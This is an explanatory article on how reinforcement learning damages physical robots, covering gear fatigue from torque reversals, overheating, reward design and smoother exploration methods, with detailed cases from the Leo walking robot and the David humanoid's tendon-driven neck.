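# Hardware damage and self-harm during reinforcement learning on physical robots

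## How a robot learns by trial, and what breaks

Reinforcement learning is a method of teaching machines by trial and error. An engineer writes a formula that scores what a robot does, and an algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour over many attempts to raise the total score. The robot can learn to walk without anyone specifying how. Most work in the field uses simulated robots, which aren't damaged by falls. A physical robot can wear out its motors and gears before it has learned anything useful. Leo, a two-legged walking robot at Delft University of Technology, is an extreme case. In *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017) report that Leo's gearboxes withstand only five minutes of learning unless it starts from a hand-written controller.

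Self-harm here means damage caused by the robot's own motor commands. The term does not imply intention. A learning algorithm works with numbers for positions, commands and scores, but it has none for the condition of the gears unless an engineer adds one.

### The learning loop

Several times a second, the robot's sensors deliver a state: joint angles, joint speeds, the tilt of the body. A policy, which is a rule and often a neural network, turns that state into an action, meaning a command to the motors. The motors carry it out, the robot arrives in a new state, and the scoring formula yields a number, the reward. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard statement of the goal, which is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Written out from time t, that sum, the return, is

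G_t = r_(t+1) + γ·r_(t+2) + γ²·r_(t+3) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so each further step into the future counts for a little less.

Discounting limits how late a consequence can arrive and still affect what the robot learns. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot for researchers who normally work in simulation, and lists a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a step of 0.12 seconds for one of the robot's two learning algorithms. If the discount applies at each step, a reward 12 seconds away has 37 per cent of its full weight, and a reward one minute away has less than 1 per cent. A gear tooth that breaks forty hours later has practically no weight.

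Many tasks also divide the robot's experience into episodes, each consisting of one attempt followed by a reset to a starting position. Resetting takes a line of code in simulation, but in a laboratory somebody usually has to pick the robot up and put it back.

### Exploration noise and the first few minutes

A policy that always issued the command it currently rates best would rarely discover a better one, so engineers add randomness. In the usual recipe, as Raffin and colleagues write it,

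a_t = μ(s_t) + ε_t

where μ(s_t) is the policy's own command in state s_t and ε_t is exploration noise, a fresh random number from a bell curve at every step. Suppose the policy's command is to hold a knee at 10 degrees. With noise, the successive commands might be 12, 7, 11 and 8 degrees, and the motor chases all of them. Raffin and colleagues point out that the resulting jerks can damage motors and add wear. There is also a less obvious drawback: a real mechanism smooths out very fast commands, so neighbouring disturbances partly cancel. The robot then takes the shaking without exploring much.

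However, exploration can be random without being jerky. The other algorithm on the Open Ant picks from eight prepared leg movements, each a smooth half-second motion along a ramp or a half-sine curve, and it picks at random about a quarter of the time. *Fade to... Red?* (2026) proposes a schedule of "coloured" noise, in which successive values resemble one another, to reduce jerk.

Early behaviour is close to random even apart from the noise. An untrained network starts with arbitrary weights, so its commands bear no relation to the task. Some algorithms also begin with a period of random actions to collect data. The software that Lupu and colleagues adapted for the Open Ant sets this period at 5,000 steps. They cut it to 2,000, or about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot. A different reward could not have made those four minutes gentler, because the robot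 had not yet learned anything from its rewards. The unproductive stage may last much longer. Koryakovskiy (2018) warns in *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics* that methods which start without a model of the robot may fail hundreds of times before they learn anything meaningful.

### The parts at risk

An electric motor spins fast but produces little torque, or turning force, so a gearbox trades speed for torque. Its gears need a small clearance between their teeth, called backlash, to turn. When the torque changes direction, the driving tooth leaves one face of its neighbour, crosses the gap and strikes the opposite face. One such knock, called a backlash re-engagement, does little damage, but a noisy command can reverse the torque many times a minute.

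Some robots move their joints with tendons, which are cables that a motor winds in and out. These can fray where they rub on bearings. The other parts that get damaged are structural: leg shells, covers, screws, and feet. The Open Ant wore holes in its feet as it learned.

These parts fail in different ways, which matters when deciding what caused a failure. A part breaks suddenly when a single load exceeds what it can bear, typically in a fall. *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators* (2023) describes the stress on the drives at impact as a common cause of damage to heavy robots.

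Fatigue is damage that builds up from repeated loads, each too small to break a part on its own. Engineers estimate how many load cycles a part survives, and from that the mean time between failures, which is the average running time before something breaks. Fatigue failures are hard to trace to any one moment, because a gear tooth that snaps in the third hour may have taken most of the damage in the first.

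Overheating follows a simple balance, which Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, write for a single motor as

C·(dT/dt) = I²·R_d − (T − T_E)/R

Here T is the motor's temperature, T_E is the temperature of the surroundings, I is the current, R_d is the electrical resistance of the windings, C is the motor's heat capacity, and R is its thermal resistance. Torque is roughly proportional to current, so doubling the torque roughly quadruples the heat. Under a constant load, the temperature settles at T_E + R·I²·R_d.

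A motor's temperature responds slowly to extra heating. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, calculate that 10 watts of extra heating in one motor of the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, raises its temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds and by about 20 degrees once it settles. A training episode lasts seconds, so a reward based on the measured temperature would hardly distinguish a gait that overheats the motor from one that does not. An average over the joints doesn't help much either, because the Go2 shuts down when any one motor reaches about 86 °C. A shutdown is protection rather than damage, but *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) notes that sustained overheating may damage the hardware.

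### Two rewards for one kind of robot

The Open Ant copies a well-known simulated robot, and the two have quite different rewards. Gymnasium's *Ant*, a test problem in an open-source software library, has a four-legged body with eight motorised joints. Its reward at each step, with the default weights, is

r = 1 + v − 0.5·‖a‖² − 0.0005·‖F‖²

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright, which in practice means keeping the torso between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high. The forward speed is v. The last two terms penalize large actions a (torques, on a scale from −1 to 1) and large contact forces F. Version 4 of the environment left out the contact penalty by default, while version 5 includes it but lets the user set its weight to zero.

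Both penalties are integrity terms, the parts of a reward that penalize stress on the robot's body. They measure that stress crudely. If all eight joints push at half strength, the action penalty is 1 per step, equal to the reward for moving at one metre per second. But the penalty depends only on the size of the torque, not its direction. A joint that holds +0.5 gets the same penalty as one that flips between +0.5 and −0.5 at every step, although the flipping would hammer a real machine's gear teeth. The contact penalty is weaker still. Gymnasium clips each of the 78 force components to the range from −1 to 1 before squaring it, so the penalty cannot exceed 0.039 per step, about a twenty-fifth of the bonus for staying upright. Beyond the clipping point, a hard landing and a very hard landing get the same penalty. Neither the flipping nor the hard landings damage a simulated robot.

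On the physical Open Ant, Lupu and colleagues reward progress alone:

r_t = (p_t − p_(t−1))·u_t

An overhead webcam measures p_t, the robot's position on the floor at time t, and u_t is a unit vector pointing in the direction the robot should go. The reward at each step is the distance in metres that the robot has moved in that direction since the last step. When the robot leaves a circle with a radius of 30 centimetres, u_t turns to point back towards the centre, so the robot can walk back and forth without anyone carrying it. At 3 centimetres per second in the right direction and 0.12 seconds per step, the reward is 0.0036 per step.

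As long as the arrow stays fixed, the rewards sum to (p_end − p_start)·u, because every intermediate position cancels. A robot that advances 30 centimetres collects 0.30 in total, whatever happened on the way. Discounting makes an early arrival count for more than a late one, but adds no other distinction. Suppose one robot covers the distance with smooth strides and cool motors, and another takes the same path in the same time while its knee torques keep reversing and one motor nears its cut-off temperature. Both earn the same return, because the formula doesn't include torque, temperature, impact or the number of reversals. A fall lowers the return only by the progress it prevents. A broken leg lowers the reward only after it breaks, and only to the extent that the robot then walks more slowly.

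This was a deliberate simplification, and the robot had protections besides the reward. Lupu and colleagues gave it large motors for its size and joint limits that keep the legs from striking one another. Joint limits hold however much reward the policy could gain by breaking them, whereas an integrity term only lowers the reward for damaging behavior.

### Where the damage can come from

A reward that leaves out the robot's own condition, as the Open Ant's does, may well explain why some robots damage themselves. But at least four other things can break a learning robot, and even when the reward lacks such a term, adding it might not have prevented the damage.

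To begin with, the task itself may demand more than the machine can deliver. The torque on a knee that supports a standing robot is

τ = (m·g/n)·L·sin θ

for a robot of mass m on n legs, with gravity g, a length L from knee to ground and a leg at angle θ from the vertical. Lupu and colleagues apply this to a cheaper version of the Open Ant, which weighs 0.98 kilograms. On two legs at 45 degrees each knee needs about 0.54 newton-metres, and the motor's nominal torque is 0.28. Learning does not enter into this calculation. A hand-written controller that used the same stance would overload the same motors. Still, the angle θ is partly a matter of gait, and a straighter leg needs less torque. When Ségas and colleagues penalised predicted motor temperatures, their robot came to walk on straighter legs without any separate instruction to do so. So part of what looks like a demand of the task may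 be a habit of the policy.

A robot also visits harmful states before it has learned to avoid them. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, a post from Google's robotics group, observes that effective training requires exploring many unsafe states, and that a legged robot is very likely to fall while doing so. A penalty for falling does not prevent the first fall, because the algorithm receives the penalty only after the robot has hit the floor. If this early exploration is the main source of damage, failures should become rarer as training goes on.

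Random exploration is a separate possible cause of damage, though it acts at the same time as the reward. The natural test is to smooth the noise or switch it off while leaving the reward unchanged. If the damage then stops, the reward was not needed to explain it. The results may be mixed, though, because a change that protects one part can endanger another. In simulations of Leo, Koryakovskiy and colleagues found that keeping each action close to the previous one drastically reduced gear fatigue, but the robot still fell many times.

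When a fully trained policy scores well but is still bad for the robot, the reward is the most likely cause. Two examples involve overheating, both with policies trained in simulation. Qian and colleagues put 3 kilograms on a Unitree A1, another robot dog. A policy without a temperature term in its reward overheated the front-left knee in about 7 minutes. With the term, the robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until its battery was empty. Ségas and colleagues loaded a Go2 with 5 kilograms. Their ordinary policy ran into thermal shutdown after 19 minutes, while the one with a thermal reward lasted 174 minutes, even though the room was four degrees warmer.

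The rewards for both failed policies took some account of the robot's physical condition, and the problem was which quantities they penalized. The A1 policy was penalized for joint acceleration and abrupt changes of command, but not for torque. The Go2 policy was penalized for joint power and for uneven power across the joints. Ségas and colleagues also trained a policy with a penalty on squared torque, but they had to limit the penalty's weight because, above a certain value, the policy no longer learned to walk on every terrain.

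Finally, the simulator may not match the robot. Some of the policies that Lupu and colleagues trained in simulation earned high rewards by jittering the feet rapidly, which pushed the simulated robot forward but not the real one. Koryakovskiy lists such modelling errors, along with control delays, as indirect causes of damage to Leo; the direct causes are falls and backlash re-engagements. He also notes that exact models of impacts, friction and backlash are hard to obtain. These processes break gears, so a policy can look harmless in a simulator that leaves out the part that would have failed.

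## Leo, a walking robot that broke its gearboxes in minutes

The Delft researchers who built Leo expected it to fall and designed it accordingly. *The Design of LEO* (Schuitema, Wisse and colleagues, 2010) presented it as a machine for learning on real hardware, and *Reinforcement Learning on autonomous humanoid robots* (Schuitema, 2012) describes its construction and first experiments. Leo is about 50 centimetres tall and weighs 1.7 kilograms. Schuitema kept it small because the impact of a fall grows faster than the cube of a robot's height. Foam pads protect the top of the torso, and a leaf spring with more foam shields the hip motors. A boom supplies power, stops the robot from tipping sideways and leads it round in a circle. After a fall, Leo pushes itself up with its single arm. Its seven joints use Dynamixel RX-28 servos, which each combine a motor, a gearbox and a position sensor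 in one easily replaced package.

The first requirement on Schuitema's list was that the robot should walk for days and withstand falls and collisions between its own limbs. In simulation, a similar robot had needed at least 20 hours of practice and hundreds of falls to learn to walk. Early tests of Leo exposed weak parts unrelated to learning. The aluminium brackets sold with the servos broke several times, and the computer's heavy cooler bent the motherboard at each impact until contacts came loose.

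After fixing these, Schuitema ran an endurance test with a hand-written controller. Leo took more than 43,000 steps and covered over 6 kilometres in about 8 hours, including 2.3 hours lying down to let its motors cool. It fell 30 times, mostly on purpose to rest. A software bug ended the run. Inspection showed severe damage to the hip gearboxes, so ordinary walking was already wearing them out. A position sensor in one ankle had also failed. Later accounts treat the test as 8 hours without failure, which is true in the sense that the robot was still walking.

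### What happened when Leo learned

Leo's learning algorithm, SARSA(λ), estimates the return that will follow each possible command in each state. It normally picks the command with the highest estimate, observes what happens, and corrects the estimate. In the walking task, it chooses a command 30 times a second. Each command consists of three voltages, one for each hip and one for the knee of the swinging leg, and each voltage is one of seven evenly spaced levels from −10.7 to +10.7 volts.

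The robot chooses a command at random on 5 per cent of steps, but most of the early randomness comes from the starting estimates. These are random values meant to be higher than the reward the commands actually bring. Whenever the robot tries a command, that command's estimate drops, and another command then has the highest estimate. Until the estimates settle, the robot switches between commands almost at random, and a motor can go from full forward to full reverse within a thirtieth of a second.

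The reward took some account of the robot's condition, but no term penalised torque reversals or hard landings. Schuitema gave 300 points for each metre that the swinging foot moved forward and took away 300 for each metre backward. Each foot moves forward a metre for every metre walked, so a metre of walking earned 600 points. The robot lost 1 point per time step and 125 per fall. It also lost points for using energy. *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions* (Meijdam, 2013), a master's thesis from the same university, gives this penalty as 3 points per joule.

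Before Leo learned to walk, Schuitema had one of its legs learn the easier task of placing its foot on a stair. The torso was fixed to a stand, with the feet hanging in the air. The leg learned the task in about 15 minutes. The hip gearbox broke a few times, even though the leg carried no body weight and the robot could not fall. The twelve runs that Schuitema reports lasted roughly 13 minutes or more each, over two and a half hours in total, so a gearbox may have lasted about an hour. Knocks from torque reversals are one plausible cause of the breakages, though the foot also struck the stair.

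In one of these experiments, the robot learned to hit itself. It earned 100 points when its heel and toe both touched the stair, and lost 75 points per second. A broken toe sensor permanently signalled contact, so pressing the heel sensor was enough to finish the task. The robot learned to curl its leg backward and press its heel against its own torso. Smoother exploration would not have ruled this out, because the blow was part of the solution that earned the reward.

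Walking was much harder on the gears. After Schuitema put elastic couplings between the motors and the joints, the knee gearboxes lasted for hours, but the hip gearboxes typically broke after 5 to 10 minutes of learning to walk. A softer coupling extended this to about 30 minutes. Schuitema regarded it as the only remedy short of redesigning the robot, but it had a drawback for learning because the sensors measure the motor's position, so the algorithm gets no information about twist in the coupling.

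Leo learned to walk entirely from scratch only in simulation. This took about 5 hours of practice and thousands of falls, according to the abstract of *Reinforcement Learning on autonomous humanoid robots*; Meijdam puts the number of falls at about 5,000. Schuitema considered that too many for the real robot. The physical Leo therefore first learned to imitate a hand-written controller by observing it, then improved on it within hours.

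Meijdam gives three figures for how long Leo ran between failures: more than 8 hours with the hand-written controller, 30 minutes while it was optimising a gait, and 5 minutes when it learned from scratch. The difference between 5 and 30 minutes may reflect a change of hardware as much as less random behaviour, because Schuitema attributes the increase to softer hip couplings. Hardware is less likely to explain the 8-hour figure, because that run took place before Leo had any elastic couplings. Even with the couplings, Leo broke its hips many times faster while learning than it had without them under the hand-written controller.

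### How a torque reversal wears out a gear

Meijdam wanted to predict how long a gearbox would last under a given sequence of commands. The last gear before the output shaft, an aluminium wheel with 45 teeth, was the part that usually failed. He assumed that backlash re-engagements caused most of the damage, because their number was the main difference between learning and hand-programmed walking, apart from falls, which the foam cushioned.

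Suppose the command changes sign while the motor is pushing a leg forward. The motor turns freely through the backlash angle θ, about 0.01 radians or half a degree, and picks up speed on the way. When the teeth meet, the motor begins to twist the elastic coupling, which has stiffness k, and its momentum carries it further than its torque alone would. Meijdam treated the leg as immovable and ignored friction. All the work done by the motor then goes into the coupling, and at the moment of greatest twist φ

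T_m·(θ + φ) = ½·k·φ²

where T_m is the motor's torque. The left side is torque multiplied by the angle the motor has turned, and the right side is the energy in a twisted spring. The torque on the gear at that moment is k·φ. Solving for φ gives the peak torque:

T_max = T_m + √(T_m² + 2·T_m·θ·k)

Even with no backlash, the peak would be 2·T_m, because a spring overshoots under a sudden load. Backlash raises the peak further, and raises it more when the coupling is stiffer.

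In Meijdam's test apparatus k was 264 newton-metres per radian. A reversal at 3.2 newton-metres, about the motor's maximum, then produces

T_max = 3.2 + √(3.2² + 2·3.2·0.01·264) ≈ 8.4 newton-metres.

A reversal at a third of that torque peaks at about 3.7 newton-metres.

The next step converts torque into stress at the base of a tooth. For a gear of diameter d, width b and tooth size m (the "module", in engineering terms), Meijdam used the textbook formula

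σ_max = (2·T_max / (d·b·m))·Y

where Y combines several correction factors. For this gear, d is 18.5 millimetres, b is 4, m is 0.4 and Y is about 5.2. What matters for comparing two reversals is that the stress is proportional to the peak torque.

How many such loads a metal survives comes from a stress-life curve, which engineers obtain by loading samples over and over until they break. Standard curves assume that the stress swings equally far in both directions. A gear tooth in this model only goes from zero to the peak and back, so Meijdam divided the peak stress by √2 to find the equivalent swing, σ_ar. He also assumed a particular aluminium alloy, for which the curve is

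σ_ar = 4402·(2N)^(−0.262)

in megapascals, where N is the number of cycles to failure. Rearranged, this becomes

N = ½·(σ_ar / 4402)^(−3.82)

so doubling the stress shortens the life about 14-fold. For the two reversals above, the ratio of fatigue is (8.41/3.67)^3.82, or about 24. One reversal at full torque does as much damage as 24 reversals at a third of full torque.

Finally, Meijdam added up the damage. If a tooth can survive N_i reversals of a given strength, each one uses up 1/N_i of its life. With the wear spread evenly over 45 teeth, the accumulated fatigue after p reversals is

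J = Σ 1/(45·N_i), for i = 1 to p

and the model predicts failure when J reaches 1. A learning algorithm can therefore protect the gear by reversing less often or by reversing at lower torque. The steep exponent makes the torque much more important.

The absolute numbers are less convincing. With these constants, the gear would break after about 370 reversals at full torque, or about 8,900 at a third of full torque. Choosing randomly among seven torque levels changes the sign of the torque on roughly three steps in seven, which is between eight and nine reversals a second at 20 commands a second. The model predicts that a gearbox driven this way would fail in less than two minutes.

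### The bench test

Meijdam tested the model on a servo of the kind used in Leo, with a 500-gram weight attached on a 12-centimetre arm, which gave it roughly the inertia of Leo's leg in mid-swing. The test used two voltage signals with the same seven levels, up to 13.8 volts. The first was set to a random level every 0.05 seconds, while the second could only stay at its present level or move to the next one up or down.

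The random signal destroyed three gearboxes, after 11,940, 13,380 and 11,220 seconds, an average of about 3 hours and 23 minutes. Meijdam stopped the two tests with the restricted signal after 61,620 and 62,280 seconds, more than 17 hours each, with both gearboxes still intact. Only five gearboxes were tested, but the difference was large. Limiting how fast the torque could change made the gears last at least five times as long on average. The test involved no reward, falls or footsteps.

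The test also suggests which integrity term could have protected Leo. Judging by the voltages, the average size of the torque was almost the same for both signals, at 1.82 newton-metres for the random one and 1.79 for the restricted one, so a penalty on the size of the commands would hardly have distinguished them. An energy penalty might have done better, because the motor settled at about 75 °C under the random signal and about 55 °C under the restricted one, which suggests it drew more power when it kept reversing. Leo's reward did include an energy penalty, which may have discouraged reversals indirectly.

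The model greatly underestimated gear life. The simple formula above predicted 99 seconds for the random signal, and a fuller version, which allows for the leg moving when the teeth strike, predicted 298 seconds. The gearboxes lasted over 120 times longer than the first prediction and about 40 times longer than the second. Meijdam still used the simple formula for the rest of the thesis, on the grounds that he was interested in relative improvements. The bench test supports the direction of those improvements but not their size. The simple formula predicted that the restricted signal would extend gear life about 99-fold, but the test ended before either gearbox running that signal broke, so it shows only that gear life increased at least fivefold.

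The bench test was harsher than learning on the robot in two respects, since it used a stiffer connection and a higher voltage, but the gearboxes lasted more than three hours, compared with five minutes on Leo. Meijdam concluded that random motions contributed little to the robot's short life. If damage adds up, as Meijdam assumed in his model, five minutes at the bench rate would use up about 2.5 per cent of a gear's life. The rest of the damage would have to come from something absent on the bench, and Meijdam suggested falls and footsteps.

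The 2.5 per cent may not hold for Leo itself, and Meijdam acknowledged that the experiment might not represent learning from scratch. The weight on the bench swung freely, while Leo's gears also reversed when the leg was carrying the robot's weight. He also suspected that damage to a tooth makes further damage more likely. If so, a tooth already cracked by a fall might break under knocks that an intact one would survive. Random motion could still help to explain why the hips failed most often, because the hip motors move the whole leg and, in the fuller model, a heavier limb gives a harder knock.

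The softer hip couplings provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. By Meijdam's formula, the change in stiffness should have roughly doubled the life of a gear under full-torque reversals, but gear life rose from 5 or 10 minutes to about 30. The larger increase would make sense if the couplings also softened impacts from the ground, though the formula is too unreliable to confirm this.

Later work has put more of the blame on random motion. Koryakovskiy and colleagues, citing Meijdam, describe the five-minute life as "a direct result of the aggressive nature of its learning strategy", with large and rapidly changing torques. Elsewhere in the same paper, they acknowledge that Meijdam's experiments indicated a significant contribution from falls and foot impacts. This second statement fits the evidence better, including Meijdam's bench test.

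### Limiting how fast the commands can change

Meijdam's remedy for random motion was to build the restriction from the bench test into the learning algorithm. The simplest way is a low-pass filter, which blends each new command with the previous output:

a′_t = α·a_t + (1 − α)·a′_(t−1)

Here a_t is the command chosen by the algorithm and a′_t is what reaches the motor. Suppose α = 0.36 and the motor is running at full forward when the algorithm switches to full reverse. The motor receives 0.28 of full forward at the next step and 0.18 of full reverse at the step after that. The torque still reverses, but the gear teeth meet much more gently. Such a filter is a safety layer, a component between the policy and the motors that alters commands.

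With the filter, the same command in the same state can have different effects, because the result also depends on the filter's previous output, which the algorithm doesn't receive. Adding that output to the state solves this but slows learning, because the state then has another dimension.

Meijdam's own method, PADA ("previous action-dependent action"), avoids the problem. At each step, every motor may keep its present voltage level or move to a neighbouring one, and the algorithm chooses the best of these options. A motor at full forward torque therefore takes four steps to reverse, and it does so at a third of full torque. Because the algorithm itself chooses the voltage that the motor receives, its estimates remain valid. An engineer can later remove the restriction so that the algorithm chooses among all seven levels using the same estimates.

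Meijdam compared five ways of slowing down the commands on a simulated pendulum that had to swing itself upright. A method passed if its loss of learning performance was below a third, with 95 per cent confidence. Only PADA and the plain low-pass filter passed and also extended the predicted gear life, each about twofold. On a physical pendulum, the predicted gain in gear life was again about twofold, and PADA also learned faster than the unmodified algorithm.

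The improvement was much larger in a simulation of Leo. With the unmodified algorithm, the gears were predicted to last 362 seconds. Meijdam applied the restrictions during the first 7,333 seconds, roughly the exploratory phase, and then switched back to the unmodified algorithm. PADA and a strong low-pass filter each raised the prediction to about 39,000 seconds, 108 times as long. Of the two, only PADA kept its performance after the switch.

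This result is easy to overrate because Meijdam extrapolated each gear life from the first 1,200 commands, which cover 40 seconds of learning, and left out falls and footsteps. If the bench estimate of 2.5 per cent is roughly right, removing every random reversal would have added less than ten seconds to Leo's five minutes. The predicted 362 seconds is close to those five minutes, but probably by coincidence, since the same formula gave 99 seconds for gearboxes that lasted over three hours. Meijdam recognised that only a test on Leo could show whether the robot would last longer, but he did not run one because the hardware was too delicate.

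### Nine ways of exploring

Four years later, Koryakovskiy and colleagues studied how PADA affected the number of falls. They compared nine rules for choosing commands in a simulation of Leo, with 50 training runs for each rule. The reward again favoured fast, energy-efficient walking, so differences between the rules come from how the robot explored and which commands it was allowed to give.

Two of the rules are standard. "Greedy" always picks the command with the highest estimate, and "ε-greedy" does the same except on 5 per cent of steps, when it picks at random. Another rule, OU, adds noise from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random signal that drifts slowly instead of jumping. It has the same purpose as the smoother exploration Raffin and colleagues later developed for neural networks. Most of the remaining rules combine drifting noise with PADA's limit, or apply one of the two only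 on the exploratory 5 per cent of steps.

In the table, fatigue is the total J over all of training, so a value of 79 means the model predicts 79 worn-out gears. Gear life after training is the predicted time to failure with exploration switched off. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Rule | How it picks a command | Fatigue J in training | Falls in training | Gear life after training (minutes) | Return |
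|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Highest estimate | 68.7 ± 34.0 | 1,984 ± 241 | 12.7 ± 8.9 | 1,908 ± 193 |
| ε-greedy | Highest estimate; any command at random on 5% of steps | 79.1 ± 21.2 | 3,529 ± 351 | 11.7 ± 4.7 | 2,109 ± 122 |
| PADA | Always within one level of the previous command | 1.9 ± 1.1 | 5,099 ± 399 | 699 ± 357 | 1,824 ± 180 |
| PADA-2 | Always within two levels of the previous command | 4.9 ± 1.0 | 2,962 ± 206 | 166 ± 57 | 1,930 ± 150 |
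| OU | Highest estimate plus drifting noise | 58.3 ± 2.3 | 15,919 ± 144 | 54.4 ± 27.3 | 3,501 ± 110 |
| ε-PADA | Highest estimate; a command near the previous one on 5% of steps | 55.5 ± 22.1 | 2,478 ± 294 | 18.5 ± 10.9 | 2,193 ± 129 |
| ε-OU | Highest estimate; drifting noise on 5% of steps | 63.2 ± 30.8 | 2,098 ± 246 | 15.8 ± 12.3 | 2,012 ± 154 |
| OU-PADA | PADA's limit plus drifting noise | 2.9 ± 2.7 | 12,435 ± 227 | 1,292 ± 855 | 2,811 ± 174 |
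| AC-OU | Highest estimate; previous command plus noise on 5% of steps | 49.7 ± 21.7 | 2,348 ± 288 | 21.1 ± 10.9 | 1,951 ± 176 |

The fatigue figures come from Meijdam's model, so they are useful for comparing the rules but are not a count of real gears. They also exclude damage from falls.

PADA reduced fatigue about 40-fold compared with ε-greedy, but the robot fell about 1,600 more times. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that a stumbling robot may need to reverse a joint quickly to catch itself, which PADA prevents. In support of this explanation, PADA-2, which allows the voltage to change twice as fast, had roughly 40 per cent fewer falls than PADA, though more than twice the fatigue. Meijdam had found no significant difference in fall rates between PADA and the unmodified algorithm, but he ran only 15 simulated trials per method.

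PADA-2 caused both less fatigue and fewer falls than ε-greedy, the standard rule. It had a sixteenth of the fatigue and about 570 fewer falls, though its return was slightly lower. None of the nine rules had both the lowest fatigue and the fewest falls. The authors conclude that minimising both fatigue and falls would take a faster learning algorithm.

The results for the greedy rule deserve more attention than the paper gives them, because this rule adds no exploration noise and so comes close to a test that would separate noise from other causes of wear. At the start of training, its predicted gear life was 4.4 minutes, the same as for ε-greedy. The difference in total fatigue between the two was well within the margin of error. In this simulation, removing ε-greedy's 5 per cent of random commands did almost nothing to protect the gears, because the wear came from the other 95 per cent,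 the policy's highest-rated commands.

Inexperience probably accounts for some of that wear, since fatigue accumulated more slowly after about 25 minutes. But even after training, the gaits learned under the greedy and ε-greedy rules had a predicted gear life of only about 12 minutes, and the ε-greedy gait still switched its voltages back and forth at high frequency. Neither inexperience nor exploration noise can explain this, because the policies were already trained and exploration was off. The algorithm had learned a gait with frequent reversals, which the reward did not directly penalize.

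The evidence that the reward was responsible is mixed. OU, the rule with the highest return, produced a gait with a predicted gear life of 54 minutes. OU-PADA's return was about a fifth lower, but its predicted gear life was over 21 hours, with a very wide margin of error. This is the pattern to expect if the reward favours a gait that is harder on the gears. However, OU-PADA also had a much higher return than the greedy and ε-greedy rules, whose gaits wore out the gears in minutes. Those two rules had failed to find a gait that was both gentler on the gears and higher in return. Limiting the commands reduced wear without any change to the reward.

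The fatigue figures don't account for hard footsteps or falls. After training with OU, the simulated robot lifted its legs high and brought them down fast. Its foot was moving at 0.87 metres per second just before it landed, compared with 0.66 after training with ε-greedy. The authors presume that these steps would do more damage to a real robot. OU produced the best return, but the robot fell almost 16,000 times during that training.

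Koryakovskiy and colleagues did not try any of this on the real Leo, because the experiments would have kept damaging it. For robots that are harmed most by falls, they recommend the greedy rule or one that explores gently on a few steps. For robots that can withstand falls but have weak gears, they recommend PADA or one of its variants, and they place Leo in this group because its gears are aluminium. Meijdam's bench test casts doubt on that choice. If falls and footsteps broke Leo's gearboxes, PADA's additional falls could have done more damage than its smoother commands prevented.

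## Jerky commands and motor wear on a tendon-driven robot

The damage to Leo had several possible causes, because the robot was falling and stamping its feet while its commands were still close to random. The effect of jerky commands is easier to isolate on David, a humanoid robot at the German Aerospace Center. Its neck is an elastic column that bends when motors pull on four tendons, so falling and stamping could not have caused damage. When Raffin and colleagues trained the neck with ordinary exploration noise, they had to stop the experiment early because the rapidly changing commands were damaging the tendons, and friction on the bearings would have broken the tendons. Jerky motion can also wear out motors, but the danger on David was to the tendons.

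### What the neck had to learn

The task was to move the head to a given position and orientation within five seconds. Thirty times a second, the policy adjusted the force in each tendon by at most 5 newtons. A faster controller regulated the motor currents 3,000 times a second. The reward rose as the head got closer to its target, and it included an integrity term, a small penalty for changing the command from one step to the next. A safety layer kept every tendon force between 10 and 40 newtons.

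Ordinary noise was still unsafe with these protections in place. *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, Raffin's doctoral thesis (2025), gives bounded tendon forces as an example of how to prevent tendon damage. The bounds prevent overloading, but a tendon can still rub back and forth on a bearing when the force is within bounds.

The penalty had a different weakness. Suppose the policy's own command is μ and the noise has standard deviation σ. If the noise hardly moves the robot within one step, the average squared change in one command is

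E[(a_(t+1) − a_t)²] ≈ (μ_(t+1) − μ_t)² + 2σ²

The policy can reduce the first term by choosing smoother commands, but it can lower the second only by reducing the noise itself. David's learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), discourages this by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward and adjusting the bonus to keep the randomness near a set level. A larger penalty would therefore have done little about the shaking unless it outweighed this bonus.

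### Why shaking explores so little

Independent disturbances partly cancel before they move the robot, and a simple model of a sluggish body shows by how much:

p_t = 0.9·p_(t−1) + 0.1·a_t

where a_t is the command and p_t is the resulting position. If a disturbance of size 1 lasts for eight steps, the body moves by 0.57. With independent noise of standard deviation 1, the body typically strays by only 0.23, although the command typically jumps by 1.4 at every step.

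Raising the noise would move the body further but also make the jumps larger. Running the controller faster makes the body move less, because more disturbances cancel out before it has time to respond.

### Making the noise depend on the state

Raffin and colleagues' solution, generalized state-dependent exploration (gSDE), replaces the fresh random number at each step with a random function of the robot's state:

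a_t = μ(s_t) + θ_ε·z(s_t), with θ_ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

The vector z(s_t) contains the outputs of the policy network's last hidden layer, which summarise the current state. The random weights θ_ε turn this vector into a disturbance. The algorithm draws new weights every n steps, and between draws the same state always gets the same disturbance. A physical robot moves gradually from one state to the next, so the disturbance also changes gradually between draws.

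Suppose z has only two components and the algorithm has drawn the weights 3 and −2. The table shows the resulting disturbances to one tendon next to independent noise of similar size. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Step | Independent noise (newtons) | z₁ | z₂ | gSDE: 3·z₁ − 2·z₂ (newtons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | +2.00 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.98 | 0.53 | +1.88 |
| 3 | +0.8 | 0.95 | 0.56 | +1.73 |
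| 4 | −2.6 | 0.91 | 0.60 | +1.53 |
| 5 | +1.1 | 0.86 | 0.64 | +1.30 |

The independent noise changes by 3.2 newtons per step on average, and the gSDE noise by 0.18. David's commands are changes in force, so successive disturbances add up. After five steps, the independent noise has slackened the tendon by 0.2 newtons overall, while the gSDE noise has tightened it by 8.4. The gSDE noise bends the neck noticeably, which lets the algorithm test whether that movement is an improvement.

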